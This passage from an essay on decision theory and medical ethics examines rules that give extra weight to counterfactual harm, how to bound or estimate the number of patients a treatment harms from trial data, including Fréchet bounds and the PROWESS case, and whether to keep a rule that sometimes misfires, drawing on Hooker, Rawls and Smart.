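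Sawant and Stensrud propose going back to expected utility. A treatment would count as harmful only if it lowered patients' average utility. Each treatment then has a single number, so the ranking of treatments can't form a cycle. But the ranking depends heavily on how good or bad each outcome is judged to be, as two of their sets of scores show.

| Scores for the six outcomes, worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
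|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Both sets of scores rank the outcomes in the same order but the treatments in opposite orders. For any ranking of the three treatments, there is a choice of scores that produces it. That is uncomfortable, but a physician choosing between a risk of death and a risk of drug resistance has to decide how bad each one is.

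This proposal also gives up the harm weight, which is more than the problem requires. If a hospital measures each harm by its size, as Richens and colleagues do, the score of a switch is the rise in average utility minus (*w* − 1) times the expected harm. That score can be positive only if average utility rises, so the hospital can never return to where it began through a series of switches. The weighted rule also rules out such cycles when the outcome is life or death, since a switch passes only if it saves more people than it kills. A trader could not run a money pump on the player with the two revolvers, because that player refuses some good offers but never accepts a bad one.

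### Preferences over whole situations

Koch and colleagues defend even the rules that produce cycles. In their theory, a physician ranks whole situations rather than just the outcomes of treatments. Each situation includes the treatment she chose and how every patient would have done on the alternatives, so giving strong antibiotics instead of no treatment is a different situation from giving strong antibiotics instead of weak ones.

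Suppose she scores each situation by the number of patients who do better than they would have on the alternative. With the patients divided as in the table, strong instead of none scores 40, weak instead of strong scores 40, and none instead of weak scores 40. The three opposite choices score 20 each. The first three situations tie for first and the other three tie for last, so there is no cycle.

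Koch and colleagues then apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to these situations. A physician's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if she maximizes some expected counterfactual utility. The Allais paradox also disappears, because winning nothing when the other lottery would have paid $3,000 is now a different outcome from winning nothing when both pay nothing. The two experiments therefore no longer mix in a 75% chance of the same outcome. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, the philosophers Bradley and Stefánsson had reached a similar conclusion by extending a theory of Richard Jeffrey's to cover what could have been.

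The theorem covers the weighted rule at any finite value of *w*, but not the strict rule, which violates continuity. Suppose a physician prefers a new drug that saves ten people and kills nobody to the old drug, and prefers the old drug to a new one that kills. Continuity implies that she should accept the safe drug over the old one even with some tiny chance that it is the deadly one. The strict rule forbids this however small the chance is, which is the problem of risk again.

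Koch and colleagues recover standard utility from their theory by adding a fifth axiom, that outcomes under the options not chosen are irrelevant. In both divisions A and B of the original 100 patients, 70 survive on the new drug, but the drug kills 20 in division A and nobody in division B. A physician who accepts the fifth axiom is indifferent between using the drug in A and using it in B, while one who gives extra weight to harm prefers to use it in B. Both physicians are consistent, but they disagree about whether the 20 deaths are worse because they were avoidable.

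In a May 2026 blog post about Koch and colleagues' paper, Gelman did not see the appeal of utilities based on counterfactuals and had never thought regret made sense as a concept in decision theory. Koch and colleagues reply to critics in general that statisticians should not tell people which utility to have, only which decision is best for the utility they have.

Their theorem answers the charge of self-contradiction, but this kind of consistency is easy to achieve. The victim of the money pump could also say that having A instead of B is different from having A instead of C, and that each swap improved on the option it replaced, but would still have lost three dollars. Similarly, the hospital has paid for three changes of treatment, and its patients now get exactly the care they got before.

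### One pair at a time or all together

Koch and colleagues accept that cycles can appear when we look only at treatments and their outcomes. They call a choice menu-dependent if the physician considers only the options in front of her, for example if she compares strong and weak antibiotics without considering no treatment. They show that in such choices, a utility that applies the same formula to both options in a pair can produce cycles unless it leads to the same choices as a standard utility.

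For the tuberculosis example, they recommend context-dependent choice, in which the physician gives each of the three treatments a single score that takes account of the other two. Since every treatment has one score, the ranking can't be circular. If strong antibiotics rank first, they still rank first after the hospital runs out of weak ones, as long as the physician keeps weak ones in the calculation.

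But then a treatment that nobody picks, or that isn't even available, can change which of the others the physician chooses. In Koch and colleagues' example, all patients survive on drug A and half survive on drug B. Their utility gives A one point for each patient who would have died on a third drug, C, and gives B one point for each patient who lives on B. Suppose there are 100 patients. If a quarter would survive on C, A beats B by 75 points to 50. If three quarters would survive on C, A gets only 25 points and the physician chooses B. Few people would want that utility, and they show that a different one can avoid the reversal.

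The problem also arises with more natural utilities. Suppose the physician gives each option for tuberculosis a point every time a patient does better on it than on another option on the list. If the only options are strong antibiotics and leaving patients untreated, strong antibiotics win by 40 to 20. Adding weak antibiotics puts all three level at 60. If a second company then sells an identical weak antibiotic under another name, leaving patients untreated rises to 100 points, strong antibiotics rise to 80, and both weak brands stay at 60. It is now best to leave patients untreated, only because a drug that nobody should take is sold under a second name.

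*Success-Odds* (2020) offers a similar remedy for three dice that beat one another in a circle. It compares each die with a mixture of all three, rather than with each of the others, and the three come out equal. But the result depends on which dice are in the mixture. Removing the third die puts the first ahead of the second again.

A hospital could instead measure every treatment from one fixed baseline. At *w* = 1, strong antibiotics rank first if the baseline is no treatment, weak antibiotics if it is strong antibiotics, and no treatment if it is weak antibiotics. Each of these rankings is consistent. The cycle returns only if the hospital adopts the top-ranked treatment and makes it the new baseline. This is the usual practice in medicine, where the standard of care changes as better treatments appear.

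Context-dependent choice therefore prevents cycles only while the list of treatments stays the same. Drugs reach the market one at a time, and each trial usually compares a new drug with the current standard. Researchers can't list a treatment that nobody has invented yet. The practical problem is now deciding which treatments belong on the list, and a hospital that revises its list every year could still pay to switch back and forth between them.

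How serious this is depends on whether the hospital notices. Loomes and Sugden show that, under their general version of regret theory, a person with circular preferences would not keep trading until they were bankrupt. A hospital that remembered dropping the no-treatment option two years earlier would presumably look at all three options before going back to it. That is sensible, but it means the physicians must sometimes overrule the pairwise comparison.

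### Refusing small steps

The weighted rule has another inconsistency, which arises without a cycle of swaps, even in simple choices between life and death. Suppose outcomes are independent and *w* = 2, so each rescue scores +1 and each death −2. The player with the six-chamber revolver should then switch only if switching more than doubles the odds of survival.

| Switch | Saved | Killed | Score | Choice |
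|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 chambers to 7 | 6/42 | 5/42 | −4/42 | Stay |
| 7 chambers to 8 | 7/56 | 6/56 | −5/56 | Stay |
| 6 chambers to 12 | 11/72 | 5/72 | 1/72 | Switch |

The player would also refuse to go from 8 chambers to 9, and would refuse each further chamber up to 12. He therefore keeps the six-chamber gun if he is offered one extra chamber at a time, but if he is offered the 12-chamber gun at the start, he takes it and halves his risk of death. Among 1,200 players, 200 would die in the first case and 100 in the second.

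Each small step redraws which players would die. For every 100 players, the single jump to 12 chambers saves about 15 and kills about 7. The six small steps would save about 65 and kill about 57, because the same player can be killed by one step and saved by another. Both routes prevent a net total of about 8 deaths, but a player who goes step by step has to count about eight times as many harms.

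Koch and colleagues' theorem doesn't remove the problem. A player can satisfy all four axioms while refusing to swap a six-chamber gun for one with seven chambers but agreeing to swap it for one with 12, because the two swaps count as different situations. Comparing every gun with the six-chamber one gives a single, consistent ranking, which puts 12 chambers first but 10 chambers below six. A player who followed it would still choose the six-chamber gun over the 10-chamber one, and so a higher risk of death, whenever the 12-chamber gun was unavailable.

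In medicine, the damage depends on how improvements arrive. Suppose a hospital uses the drug with 60% survival, and unrelated drugs with 65%, 70% and 80% survival appear one after another. At *w* = 2 the hospital refuses the first two and adopts the third, so its patients miss the earlier gains but eventually get the best drug. If a drug company needed income from the 65% drug to develop the 80% one, it might never develop the better drug. A company that understood the rule would also have a reason to hold back small improvements until it could combine them into one large enough for the hospital to adopt.

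The rule is less of an obstacle when each new treatment is a modest revision of the last, such as a purer version of the same drug, because the new version will probably save nearly everyone the old one saved. The rule holds back progress most when a new treatment works differently and so helps and harms different people than the old one did.

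## Estimating how many people an option harms

A hospital that uses the weighted rule needs to know how many patients the new drug would kill. Survival rates of 60% and 70% don't determine that number, and neither would a larger or more careful trial.

### Why a perfect trial leaves a gap

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign patients to an old drug or a new one, so the two groups are alike on average. Each group's survival rate shows how patients in general do on that drug. But nobody is in both groups, so the trial can't show whether the people who would live on one drug are the same people who would live on the other.

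*Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (Chen, Roth and Spiess, 2025) gives an example that can be adapted to the choice between two drugs. In one large population, half the people would live on either drug and half would die on either. In another, the new drug would save half and kill the other half. A trial in either population would show 50% survival on both drugs, however many people took part.

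The trial does set limits. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the survival rate on the old drug and *p*<sub>1</sub> the rate on the new one. Everyone in the killed group lives on the old drug, so the group's share of patients can't exceed *p*<sub>0</sub>. Everyone in it also dies on the new drug, so its share can't exceed 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>. The saved share minus the killed share equals *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>, and the saved share can't be negative, so the killed share must be at least *p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>. Together,

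max(0, *p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) ≤ P(killed) ≤ min(*p*<sub>0</sub>, 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)

The Fréchet bounds are the lowest and highest shares of patients a drug could have harmed, given the survival rates with and without it. If a trial finds that a new drug raised survival from 60% to 70%, the bounds are 0% and 30%. If the drug had instead lowered survival from 70% to 60%, they would be 10% and 40%, and the trial would show that the drug kills at least one patient in ten.

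Sarvet and Stensrud point out that the two limits are equal only when the outcome of one option is certain. If a snakebite is always fatal without treatment, an antidote can't kill anyone who would otherwise have lived. In most other cases, the limits are far enough apart to affect the decision. At a harm weight of 2, switching to the 70% drug scores anywhere from +10 to −20 per hundred patients. A new drug would need more than 80% survival to score above zero regardless of how many patients would survive on both drugs.

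### What patients' records can add

Researchers can narrow the range by calculating the bounds for each group of patients with the same recorded characteristics, then adding up the results. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients have a mild form of the disease and 40 have a severe form. In another hospital with the same overall survival rates, half the patients carry a gene that affects how they respond.

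| Patients | Survive on the old drug | Survive on the new drug | Number killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mild cases | 57 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 severe cases | 3 | 10 | 0 to 3 |
| All 100 | 60 | 70 | 0 to 3 |
| 50 carriers | 20 | 45 | 0 to 5 |
| 50 non-carriers | 40 | 25 | 15 to 25 |
| All 100 | 60 | 70 | 15 to 30 |

At a harm weight of 2, the switch passes if the new drug kills fewer than ten patients per hundred. The first hospital can therefore switch, but the second has to keep the old drug if it can stock only one. Severity narrows the range because it predicts who will survive on either drug, which leaves few patients who could live on the old drug but die on the new one. The gene also narrows it, by identifying a group that does worse on the new drug. A characteristic that predicts nothing would leave the range at 0 to 30.

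Koch and Imai cite several papers, including Kallus (2022), that put bounds on harm instead of estimating it exactly. The method also works outside medicine. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) calculates the smallest share of borrowers whose costs would fall if they had to make structured payments, and tightens the bounds by adjusting for the branch and the day of the week.

The pawnshop study also gets a single figure by assuming rank invariance, which means that each person has the same rank under both options. The borrower with the tenth-highest costs under one payment plan would also have the tenth-highest under the other. If the outcomes were life and death, patients would be ranked from hardiest to frailest, in the same order for both drugs. The hardiest 60 would survive on the old drug and the hardiest 70 on the new one, so the new drug would kill nobody who would have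 survived on the old one. A hospital would get an exact answer this way, but only because the assumption rules out the harm it was trying to measure.

### Comparing a trial with ordinary practice

Researchers can also learn from how patients fare when they and their doctors choose the treatment. People who choose a drug may differ from those who avoid it, which is why researchers usually distrust such data. But when researchers combine the data with a trial's results, those differences can help show who would survive on which drug.

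In Mueller and Pearl's example, a treatment is safe for women but harms some men. The two drugs can show how data might reveal such a difference. Suppose a trial finds 60% survival on the old drug and 70% on the new one, for both sexes. Outside the trial, 60 of every 100 patients of each sex choose the old drug, and all of them survive. Of the 40 men and 40 women who choose the new drug, all the men survive but only 10 of the women do.

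The trial shows that if all 100 men took the new drug, 70 would survive. All 40 men who choose the new drug survive on it, so the other 30 survivors must come from the 60 men who choose the old drug. All 60 survive on the old drug, so the new one would kill 30 of them. If all 100 women took the new drug, 70 would also survive, but only 10 of them would be women who choose it. The other 60 are all the women who choose the old drug, so the new drug would kill none of them. It would also kill none of the 40 women who choose it, because they would all die on the old drug. The trial's 60% survival rate on the old drug is fully accounted for by the 60 women who choose that drug.

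If more people would die when everyone takes the new drug than when patients choose for themselves, the drug must kill at least that many extra people. Sarvet and Stensrud explain this general principle, which goes back to work by Tian and Pearl in 2000. In the example, 30 men per hundred would die if all took the new drug, and none die when they choose. Among women, 30 per hundred die either way, so this comparison gives no evidence of harm.

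Real data would rarely give such exact answers, because few groups have survival rates of 0% or 100%. The method also requires that patients in the trial resemble those outside it. *The Identification Power of Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2025) includes a condition of this kind, which is that among people with the same recorded characteristics, every combination of potential outcomes must be equally common inside and outside the trial. Trials often exclude frail patients, so this condition can easily fail. Suppose men outside the trial are healthier than those in it, and 80 of every 100 would survive on the new drug. Then 40 of the men who choose the old drug would survive on the new one, and the number killed is 20, not 30.

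### Choosing without knowing the number

If a hospital still has only a range, Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how far a choice scores below the best one. At a harm weight of 2, switching to the 70% drug could score as much as 20 points per hundred patients below staying. Staying could score at most 10 points below switching, so the hospital stays under this rule.

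With two options, this is the same as assuming that the number killed is halfway between the bounds, here 15 per hundred. Li and Pearl had earlier suggested this midpoint. How good a new drug must be to replace the 60% drug depends on how cautiously the hospital estimates the number killed.

| Assumption about the number killed | Survival the new drug must exceed at *w* = 2 |
|---|---|
| As few as possible | 60% |
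| Halfway between the bounds | 73.3% |
| Outcomes on the two drugs are independent | 75% |
| As many as possible | 80% |

Sarvet and Stensrud note that minimizing regret departs from the classical aim of maximizing expected utility. A more practical worry is that the hospital keeping the 60% drug is certain to lose ten more patients in every hundred to protect a group that may have no members.

### Counting the people in the trial

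Christy and Kowalski try to learn more from the trial by estimating how many of its participants a treatment would harm, rather than how many people it would harm in a large population.

A trial with two patients, based on an example from Chen and colleagues, shows why this could work. A computer picks one patient to take the new drug, and the other takes the old one. If one patient would live on either drug and the other would die on either, exactly one survives, whichever the computer picks. If the new drug would save one patient and kill the other, either both survive or both die. So if both survive, researchers can rule out the first possibility.

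Christy and Kowalski (2026), in a new version of *Counting Defiers*, illustrate their method with six smokers. A doctor offers three of them, chosen at random, a payment for quitting. Two of the three quit, compared with one of the three who receive no offer. The payment might also discourage some people who would have quit on their own. The doctor could have chosen the three in 20 ways. For each possible mix of patients, Christy and Kowalski count how many of those 20 choices would have produced the result the doctor saw.

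| Quit either way | Quit only if paid | Quit only if unpaid | Never quit | Choices that give the observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 of 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 20 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 of 20 |

In the bottom row, the paid group must contain two of the four people whom payment helps, which can happen in six ways, and one of the two whom it discourages, which can happen in two ways, making 12 ways in total. All three mixes fit the observed quit rates equally well, but the bottom one makes the result most likely, so the maximum likelihood estimate is that the payment would stop two of the six people from quitting.

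Christy and Kowalski apply the same method to a trial with 612 pregnant smokers. Of the 306 women offered money to quit, 69 did, compared with 26 of the 306 who received usual care. They estimate that offering payment to all 612 would cause 86 to quit and discourage none from quitting. But the 95% credible interval for the number discouraged is 0 to 71, or up to 12% of the sample. In an online experiment on organ donation, they estimate that 18% of participants would agree to donate only if the default were not to donate, with an interval of 0% to 30%.

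In their earlier work, Christy and Kowalski estimated that vitamin C would kill 7 of the 28 patients in a sepsis trial run by other researchers. They suggest such harm may help explain why ten later, larger trials had mixed results. That is possible, but mixed results are also common when a small early trial overstates a benefit.

### How much the method can detect

Christy and Kowalski's estimate of the share of women whom payment discouraged from quitting can change abruptly. If 154 of the paid women and 111 of the others had quit, it would have jumped from zero to 36%, even though the average effect would still have been 14 percentage points.

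Chen and colleagues explain the jump by proving that in large trials, apart from a few borderline cases, the estimate goes to one end of the Fréchet bounds. The estimated number harmed is as low as possible if both success rates are on the same side of one half, and as high as possible if they are on opposite sides. In the real smoking trial the rates were 23% and 8%, both below one half. In the altered version they are 50.3% and 36%, on opposite sides. One half has no special significance for pregnant women or payments, so the estimate depends on the two success rates and hardly at all on who was harmed. In a large trial of the 60% and 70% drugs, the method would put the number killed at about zero, even if the true number were 30 per hundred.

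Tests for the existence of harm have a similar weakness. In 2020 Kowalski described two hypothetical drugs, Vita and Mortem, each tried on 100 people. Both raised survival by 40 percentage points. Vita raised it from 10% to 50%, and the test gave no evidence that the drug killed anyone. Mortem raised it from 30% to 70%, and Kowalski concluded with 95% confidence that the drug would kill at least three people in the trial.

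The test controls false alarms, but Chen and colleagues show that no such test is good at finding real harm. For a trial of 100 people in which the drug would save at least five and kill at least five, they average the chance of detection over similar mixes of patients. A test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the mixture of benefit and harm at most 5.06% of the time, so it would raise the alarm almost as often if no such mixture existed. A test designed for one exact mix can do better, but only for that mix. In a trial of 30 people, the best test for a drug that would kill 18 and save 12 detects the mixture 31% of the time, but the same test never detects it if the drug would kill 17 and save 13.

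Christy and Kowalski themselves call the evidence weak. They also accept that, under standard assumptions, it provides no information about the wider population beyond the Fréchet bounds. The evidence is therefore of very little use to a regulator deciding about future patients.

### The claim about PROWESS

The best-known result from this line of work concerned drotrecogin alfa, a drug sold as Xigris and tested in the PROWESS trial of 1,690 patients with severe sepsis. About 31% of the control group died within 28 days, and the drug lowered the death rate by 6 percentage points. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 2001, although the rate of serious bleeding had increased by 1.5 points. The manufacturer, Eli Lilly, withdrew it in 2011.

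*A Model of a Randomized Experiment* (Kowalski, 2019) estimated that 57% of the patients would live with or without the drug, 18% would live only with it, 12% only without it, and 13% would die either way. On these figures, the drug killed two patients for every three it saved, so a physician with a harm weight of 2 would have rejected it.

The claim appears to have been dropped. According to a notice on the 2019 paper, a later paper superseded it in July 2020. The replacement illustrates the method with Vita and Mortem, and the 2026 version uses the smoking and organ donation studies. Neither presents PROWESS as an example.

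There are also good reasons to doubt the original estimate. Kowalski could not yet compute the maximum likelihood estimate for so large a trial and used a method based on least squares instead. In simulations, its typical error for each group was about 7% of the whole sample, which is large next to an estimate of 12%. With survival rates of about 69% and 75%, the Fréchet bounds for the killed group run from 0% to 25%, so 12% is close to the midpoint. Because both rates are above one half, Chen and colleagues' result implies that maximum likelihood would probably put the number killed at or near zero. That wouldn't show that Xigris was safe, since the method would probably give the same answer if the drug had killed 12% of the patients. The increase in bleeding is better evidence that Xigris killed some people, but it doesn't show how many.

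### Scores that a trial can settle

Koch and Imai ask which scores a hospital could estimate without knowing the overlap. They use losses, which are scores where lower is better. Their theorem assumes that treatment is as good as random among patients with the same recorded characteristics, which is true in a randomized trial. Under that assumption, researchers can estimate the difference in expected loss between policies if and only if the loss is additive. An additive loss is a sum of terms, each depending on the decision and on the outcome of a single option.

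The weighted rule fails this test. Suppose we replace one patient who would live on either drug and one who would die on either with one whom the new drug would save and one whom it would kill. One of the two still lives on each drug, so survival rates don't change and no trial could detect the replacement. But the score for switching changes from 0 to 1 − *w*, so it stays the same only if *w* = 1.

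An additive loss can still depend on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a physician gives a drug one point for each patient who lives and subtracts half a point for each patient who would have lived on the other drug. If 70 patients would live on the new drug and 60 on the old one, the new drug scores 70 − 30 = 40 and the old one scores 60 − 35 = 25. She would get the same 15-point gap by ignoring the other drug and giving 1.5 points for each survivor. Koch and Imai prove that, with two options, every additive loss ranks policies exactly as some standard loss does. A hospital choosing between two drugs therefore can't weigh harm and benefit differently and also estimate its score from a trial.

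With three or more options, an additive loss can lead to choices that no standard loss would. Koch and Imai use the example of a judge who can release an arrested person, order supervision, or detain the person until trial. Suppose the judge assigns a loss of 10 points to a new crime, 1 to supervision, and 3 to detention, which prevents all crime. The judge adds 4 points for detaining anyone who would have committed no crime if released.

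| Group | Offend if released | Offend if supervised | Loss from release | Loss from supervision | Loss from detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 90% | 30% | 9 | 4 | 3.4 |

The judge supervises group A and detains group B, even though the two groups' crime rates match under supervision and also match under detention. A standard loss that treats the groups alike must rank supervision and detention in the same order for both. The judge ranks them differently for the two groups because detention is harder to justify for people who would probably have stayed out of trouble anyway. The judge needs to know only the crime rate under each option, which a three-arm trial could provide.

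This allows for one kind of regret but not for the harm weight. Koch and Imai also consider an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime but would not have done so under supervision. Like a penalty for the killed group, it depends on two potential outcomes of the same person, so the judge can't estimate it without further assumptions. One such assumption is monotonicity, which in the choice between two drugs could mean that the new drug never kills anyone the old one would save. With binary outcomes, monotonicity makes every loss of the kind Koch and Imai study additive, but a hospital that could assume the new drug never does this would not need a harm weight.

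### Whether the number should count at all

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, along with Sarvet and Stensrud, object to basing decisions on quantities that data generally can't determine. Koch and colleagues call this a central criticism of counterfactual utilities and respond by using additive ones. For a choice between two drugs, using additive utilities means accepting most of the objection.

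The objection matters in practice. If a hospital keeps the drug with a 60% survival rate, it will record 40 deaths per hundred patients, and a trial can show that ten fewer would have died on the other drug. But the hospital can never identify the patients it protected by refusing to switch. If two hospitals disagree about whether the new drug kills 5 or 25 patients per hundred who would have survived on the old one, even an unlimited trial might not settle the disagreement.

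Sarvet and Stensrud offer another definition of harm that avoids the problem. A doctor causes interventionist harm by giving a patient a treatment with worse expected results than the alternative, given the patient's relevant features. These are the facts known before treatment that help the doctor tell which option is better on average. In support, Sarvet and Stensrud cite the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who include "obligations not to impose risks of harm" in the duty of non-maleficence.

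A patient can be harmed under one definition but not the other. Suppose a woman takes the 70% drug and dies, but would have lived on the 60% drug. She has suffered counterfactual harm but not interventionist harm, because her doctor gave her the better chance. Suppose another woman takes the 60% drug and lives, but would have died on the 70% drug. Her doctor's choice saved her life, yet it counts as interventionist harm. Calling this harm sounds odd as a description of what happened to her, but it is a reasonable criticism of the doctor, who could not have known she would be an exception.

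Interventionist harm also depends on what doctors know. If a new test shows that non-carriers do better on the old drug, giving them the new one counts as harm from then on. Sarvet and Stensrud would probably welcome this, since it gives doctors a reason to use the test. But under their definition, following "do no harm" means choosing the treatment with the best expected result for patients like this one, so the harm weight no longer affects the choice. Someone who thinks that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one will feel that this definition doesn't address their concern.

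Mueller and Pearl's example of men and women partly answers the objection, because it shows that data can sometimes reveal harm that a trial alone would miss. In the two-drug version, researchers could work out that the new drug kills 30 of every 100 men and no women, whereas a hospital that relied only on the trial would treat both sexes alike.

However, Sarvet and Stensrud can use the same data without counting the killed group. They suggest taking into account which drug the patient would choose. Men who would choose the old drug all survive on it, but only half would survive on the new one. Men who would choose the new drug all survive on it, but none would survive on the old one. A doctor can therefore save every man by prescribing the drug he asks for. For women, the new drug is at least as good as the old one, whichever they would choose.

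The two approaches recommend different drugs when the hospital must give every man the same one. Compared with the old drug, the new drug saves 40 men per hundred and kills 30. Under Sarvet and Stensrud's definition, the new drug is better because 70 men survive instead of 60, but a hospital with a harm weight of 2 keeps the old one. More data can't resolve the disagreement, since both sides already know how many men the new drug would kill.

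## Keeping a rule that sometimes gives a worse result

The weighted rule leads to more deaths in Russian roulette, but Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that a consistent principle can be worth some bad decisions, as the rule of law is worth some unjust verdicts. They also quote a poker saying, "Evaluate the strategy, not the play." A betting strategy that wins money over a thousand hands will still lose some of them, and a sensible player doesn't abandon it after one loss.

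Consistency in this sense means following the same policy in every case. A physician without circular preferences could still decide each case on its merits, so she needs another reason to bind herself to a policy.

### Reasons for having a policy

One reason to keep the rule is that people make mistakes when they decide case by case. To choose the act with the best expected result, a physician has to know all her options, the possible results of each, how good or bad they would be, and how likely they are. Hooker (2020) points out in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that people seldom know all this, and that they miscalculate even when they do, especially in a hurry. They also tend to underestimate the harm to others from acts that benefit themselves. A surgeon who has invented an operation, for example, may sincerely overrate it.

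Deliberation also takes time. Hooker imagines spending months choosing between two cheap bicycles and losing 45 minutes every working day by walking in the meantime. Getting the better bicycle can't make up for that lost time.

A policy also lets other people know what to expect. Hooker argues that if everyone felt free to lie, steal or attack people whenever they thought it would do the most good, people would put much of their effort into protecting themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) treats this argument as more controversial than the others. D. H. Hodgson and John Harsanyi thought trust would break down in such a society, but Peter Singer and David Lewis disagreed.

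The phrase "a government of laws, not of men" also suggests fairness. If two people have committed the same crime, or have the same disease, their treatment shouldn't depend on which judge or doctor they happen to see.

### When mistakes cost more than exceptions gain

A rule can be worth keeping even if it sometimes gives a worse result. Suppose a rule applies to 1,000 cases. Breaking it would gain 10 units of benefit in each of 50 cases and lose 4 units in each of the other 950.

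Someone with perfect judgment would break the rule 50 times and gain 500 units. A more realistic agent recognizes 90% of the true exceptions but also wrongly sees an exception in 15% of the other 950 cases. She gains 45 × 10 = 450 units and loses 142.5 × 4 = 570, which leaves her 120 units worse off than if she had always kept the rule.

| How the agent decides | True exceptions acted on | Mistaken exceptions | Net gain |
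|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect judgment | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Spots 90%, with 5% false alarms | 45 | 47.5 | 260 |
| Spots 90%, with 11.8% false alarms | 45 | 112.5 | 0 |
| Spots 90%, with 15% false alarms | 45 | 142.5 | −120 |
| Always breaks the rule | 50 | 950 | −3,300 |

The balance tips at a false-alarm rate of 450/3,800, or about 11.8%. Below that rate, the agent does better by using her own judgment. More generally, let *p* be the share of cases that are true exceptions, *G* the gain from breaking the rule in one of them, and *L* the loss from breaking it in any other case. If the agent spots a share *t* of the true exceptions and has a false-alarm rate of *f*, her own judgment beats the rule when

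*t* × *p* × *G* > *f* × (1 − *p*) × *L*

False alarms matter so much because true exceptions are rare. Even if the agent caught every true exception, she would gain 500 units from them and lose 570 to false alarms. As it is, she breaks the rule about 188 times, each time convinced that she should. She is right only 24% of the time and would have to be right about 29% of the time to break even.

A rule can also be worth keeping because deliberation takes effort. If the agent puts half a unit of effort into each of the 1,000 cases, the total is 500 units, as much as perfect judgment could have gained.

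### Rules of thumb and rules of a practice

In the model, a rule is a way of guessing which act would be best. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, calls this the summary view, because the rule summarizes earlier decisions. His example is someone who decides after several cases that it is best not to tell fatally ill patients their diagnosis. On this view, people should adopt a rule if they would make more mistakes without it, and may set it aside when a case is unusual.

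Rawls thought that other rules define a practice, as the rules of baseball do. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood the game. Promising is also a practice. Its purpose is to give up the freedom to reconsider so that other people can make plans, and a person who breaks a promise merely because it seemed best on the whole has misunderstood what a promise is. Rawls allowed some excuses for breaking a promise, including extremely severe consequences of keeping it.

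Rawls uses this distinction to answer a case much like that of the sheriff, in which officials could deter a wave of cruel crimes by hanging an innocent man. He asks who would have the authority to do this, and imagines an institution called "telishment", in which senior judges and other officials may secretly arrange the conviction of an innocent person during a crime wave. Nobody would know whether a convict was guilty, and everyone would have reason to fear being next. A legislator who cared only about results would therefore reject telishment. Under the laws this legislator does adopt, a judge must decide whether the defendant broke the law without considering whether a conviction would be useful.

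A hospital has a similar division of roles. If its drug committee has chosen the 60% drug, a physician can't justify ignoring that decision just by saying that another drug seemed best to her. But the committee, like the legislator, has to compare possible policies by their results. Rawls's argument gives the physician a reason to follow a policy of using the 60% drug, but it gives the committee no reason to adopt it.

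### Choosing a whole code of rules

Hooker defends rule consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if people in general internalized it, meaning that it shaped their motives as well as their beliefs. Hooker counts the effort of teaching a code against it, so a long or complicated one does badly.

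He thinks the best code would prohibit attacking people, stealing, lying and breaking promises. It would also include a weaker duty to help others, weaker because people who were allowed to commit assault whenever it helped someone else more than it hurt the victim would again be dangerous to live with. Another rule would override all of these when necessary to prevent a disaster.

The best code may rarely lead to the best act. Hooker compares a way of deciding that produces 990 ideal acts and 10 disasters with one that produces 1,000 acts that each fall slightly short of ideal. If each disaster loses 500 units of value and each shortfall loses 1, the first method loses 5,000 units and the second only 1,000, even though the second never produces the best act.

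The earlier model also shows the value of an exception for disasters. Suppose that breaking the rule gains 82 units in each of 5 emergencies and only 2 units in each of the other 45 true exceptions, so the total is still 500. Because emergencies are easier to recognize, an agent who breaks the rule only in apparent emergencies might spot 90% of the real ones and mistake only 1% of the 950 ordinary cases for one. She would then gain 369 units and lose 38, leaving her 331 units better off than if she always kept the rule.

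This works only while people agree on what counts as a disaster. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* examines whether the disaster rule is too vague. If people may call any sufficiently bad result a disaster, the false alarms return. Hooker gives a single death as an example of a disaster that can justify breaking a minor promise. By that standard, ten extra deaths in every hundred patients should count too, and a hospital following Hooker's code would have a strong reason to switch drugs.

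### Rules that apply even when they misfire

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thought that giving some wrong answers is part of what makes something a rule. Suppose a town bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet, and veterans then want to put an old army truck there as a war memorial. The truck would make no noise, but it is a vehicle. If officials allow it because it doesn't disturb the quiet, and decide every other case the same way, they are applying the purpose of the ban and might as well not have the ban. On Schauer's account, the town has a rule only if the wording gives officials a reason to refuse the truck even when the purpose doesn't.

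People might want such a rule because it controls who decides. The town council keeps more power over the park if its officials have to follow the rule's wording. That is a good thing only if the council would make better decisions than the officials.

Sherwin, another legal scholar, discusses Schauer's view of judges who make general rules while settling a particular dispute. Research on judgment suggests that these judges may focus on facts that come easily to mind and neglect background probabilities that matter just as much. Health officials who have just read about a baby injured by a vaccine could make the same mistake, because the babies it protected are much harder to picture. If they write a general rule while thinking about that one case, the error can affect many others.

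### The charge of rule worship

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagines a rule that gives the best result in 99% of cases. The rule is useful to someone who has no time to think or may be biased. But if a person has worked out the consequences, can trust the calculation, and knows that breaking the rule would be better this time, Smart calls following it "superstitious rule-worship".

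John Stuart Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, a book of tables that saves sailors from doing long astronomical calculations. Smart changes the example so that the tables are right only 99% of the time, while a direct calculation always gives the ship's true position. A sailor without time for the calculation should use the tables, but one who has done it and is sure of the result would be foolish to steer by them.

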